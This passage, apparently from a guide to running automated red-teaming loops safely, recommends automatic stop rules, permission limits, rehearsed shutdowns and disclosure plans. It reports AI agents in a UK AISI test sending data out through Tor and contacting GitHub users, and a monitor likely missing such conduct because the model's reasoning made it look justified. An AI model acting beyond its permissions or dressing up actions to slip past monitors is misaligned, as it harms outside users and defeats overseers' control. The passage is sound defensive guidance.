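Stop rules should be automatic where possible. UK AISI ended its runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of its first alert, which is quick for people. But Dreadnode's agent averaged about 225 attacks an hour, and a loop at that speed could do much more damage before anyone stopped it. The rules should also depend on what the models do, not on how they explain it. UK AISI's alarm went off because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its own monitor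 would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, recommends that teams work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It also recommends limiting those permissions, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The guidance is for cybersecurity tests. A loop that only exchanges text with a chatbot needs fewer precautions, but all of the advice applies once the attacker or target can run code or use a network.

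The disclosure plan has to cover accidents as well as findings. Before publishing its report, UK AISI notified GitHub, worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind, and helped inform the users the agents had contacted. If the loop finds a serious weakness in the bank's chatbot, the bank can change its own instructions and tools, but the fault may lie in the underlying model. In that case, the model's developer also needs to know before the details become public, because other companies' chatbots may have the same weakness.
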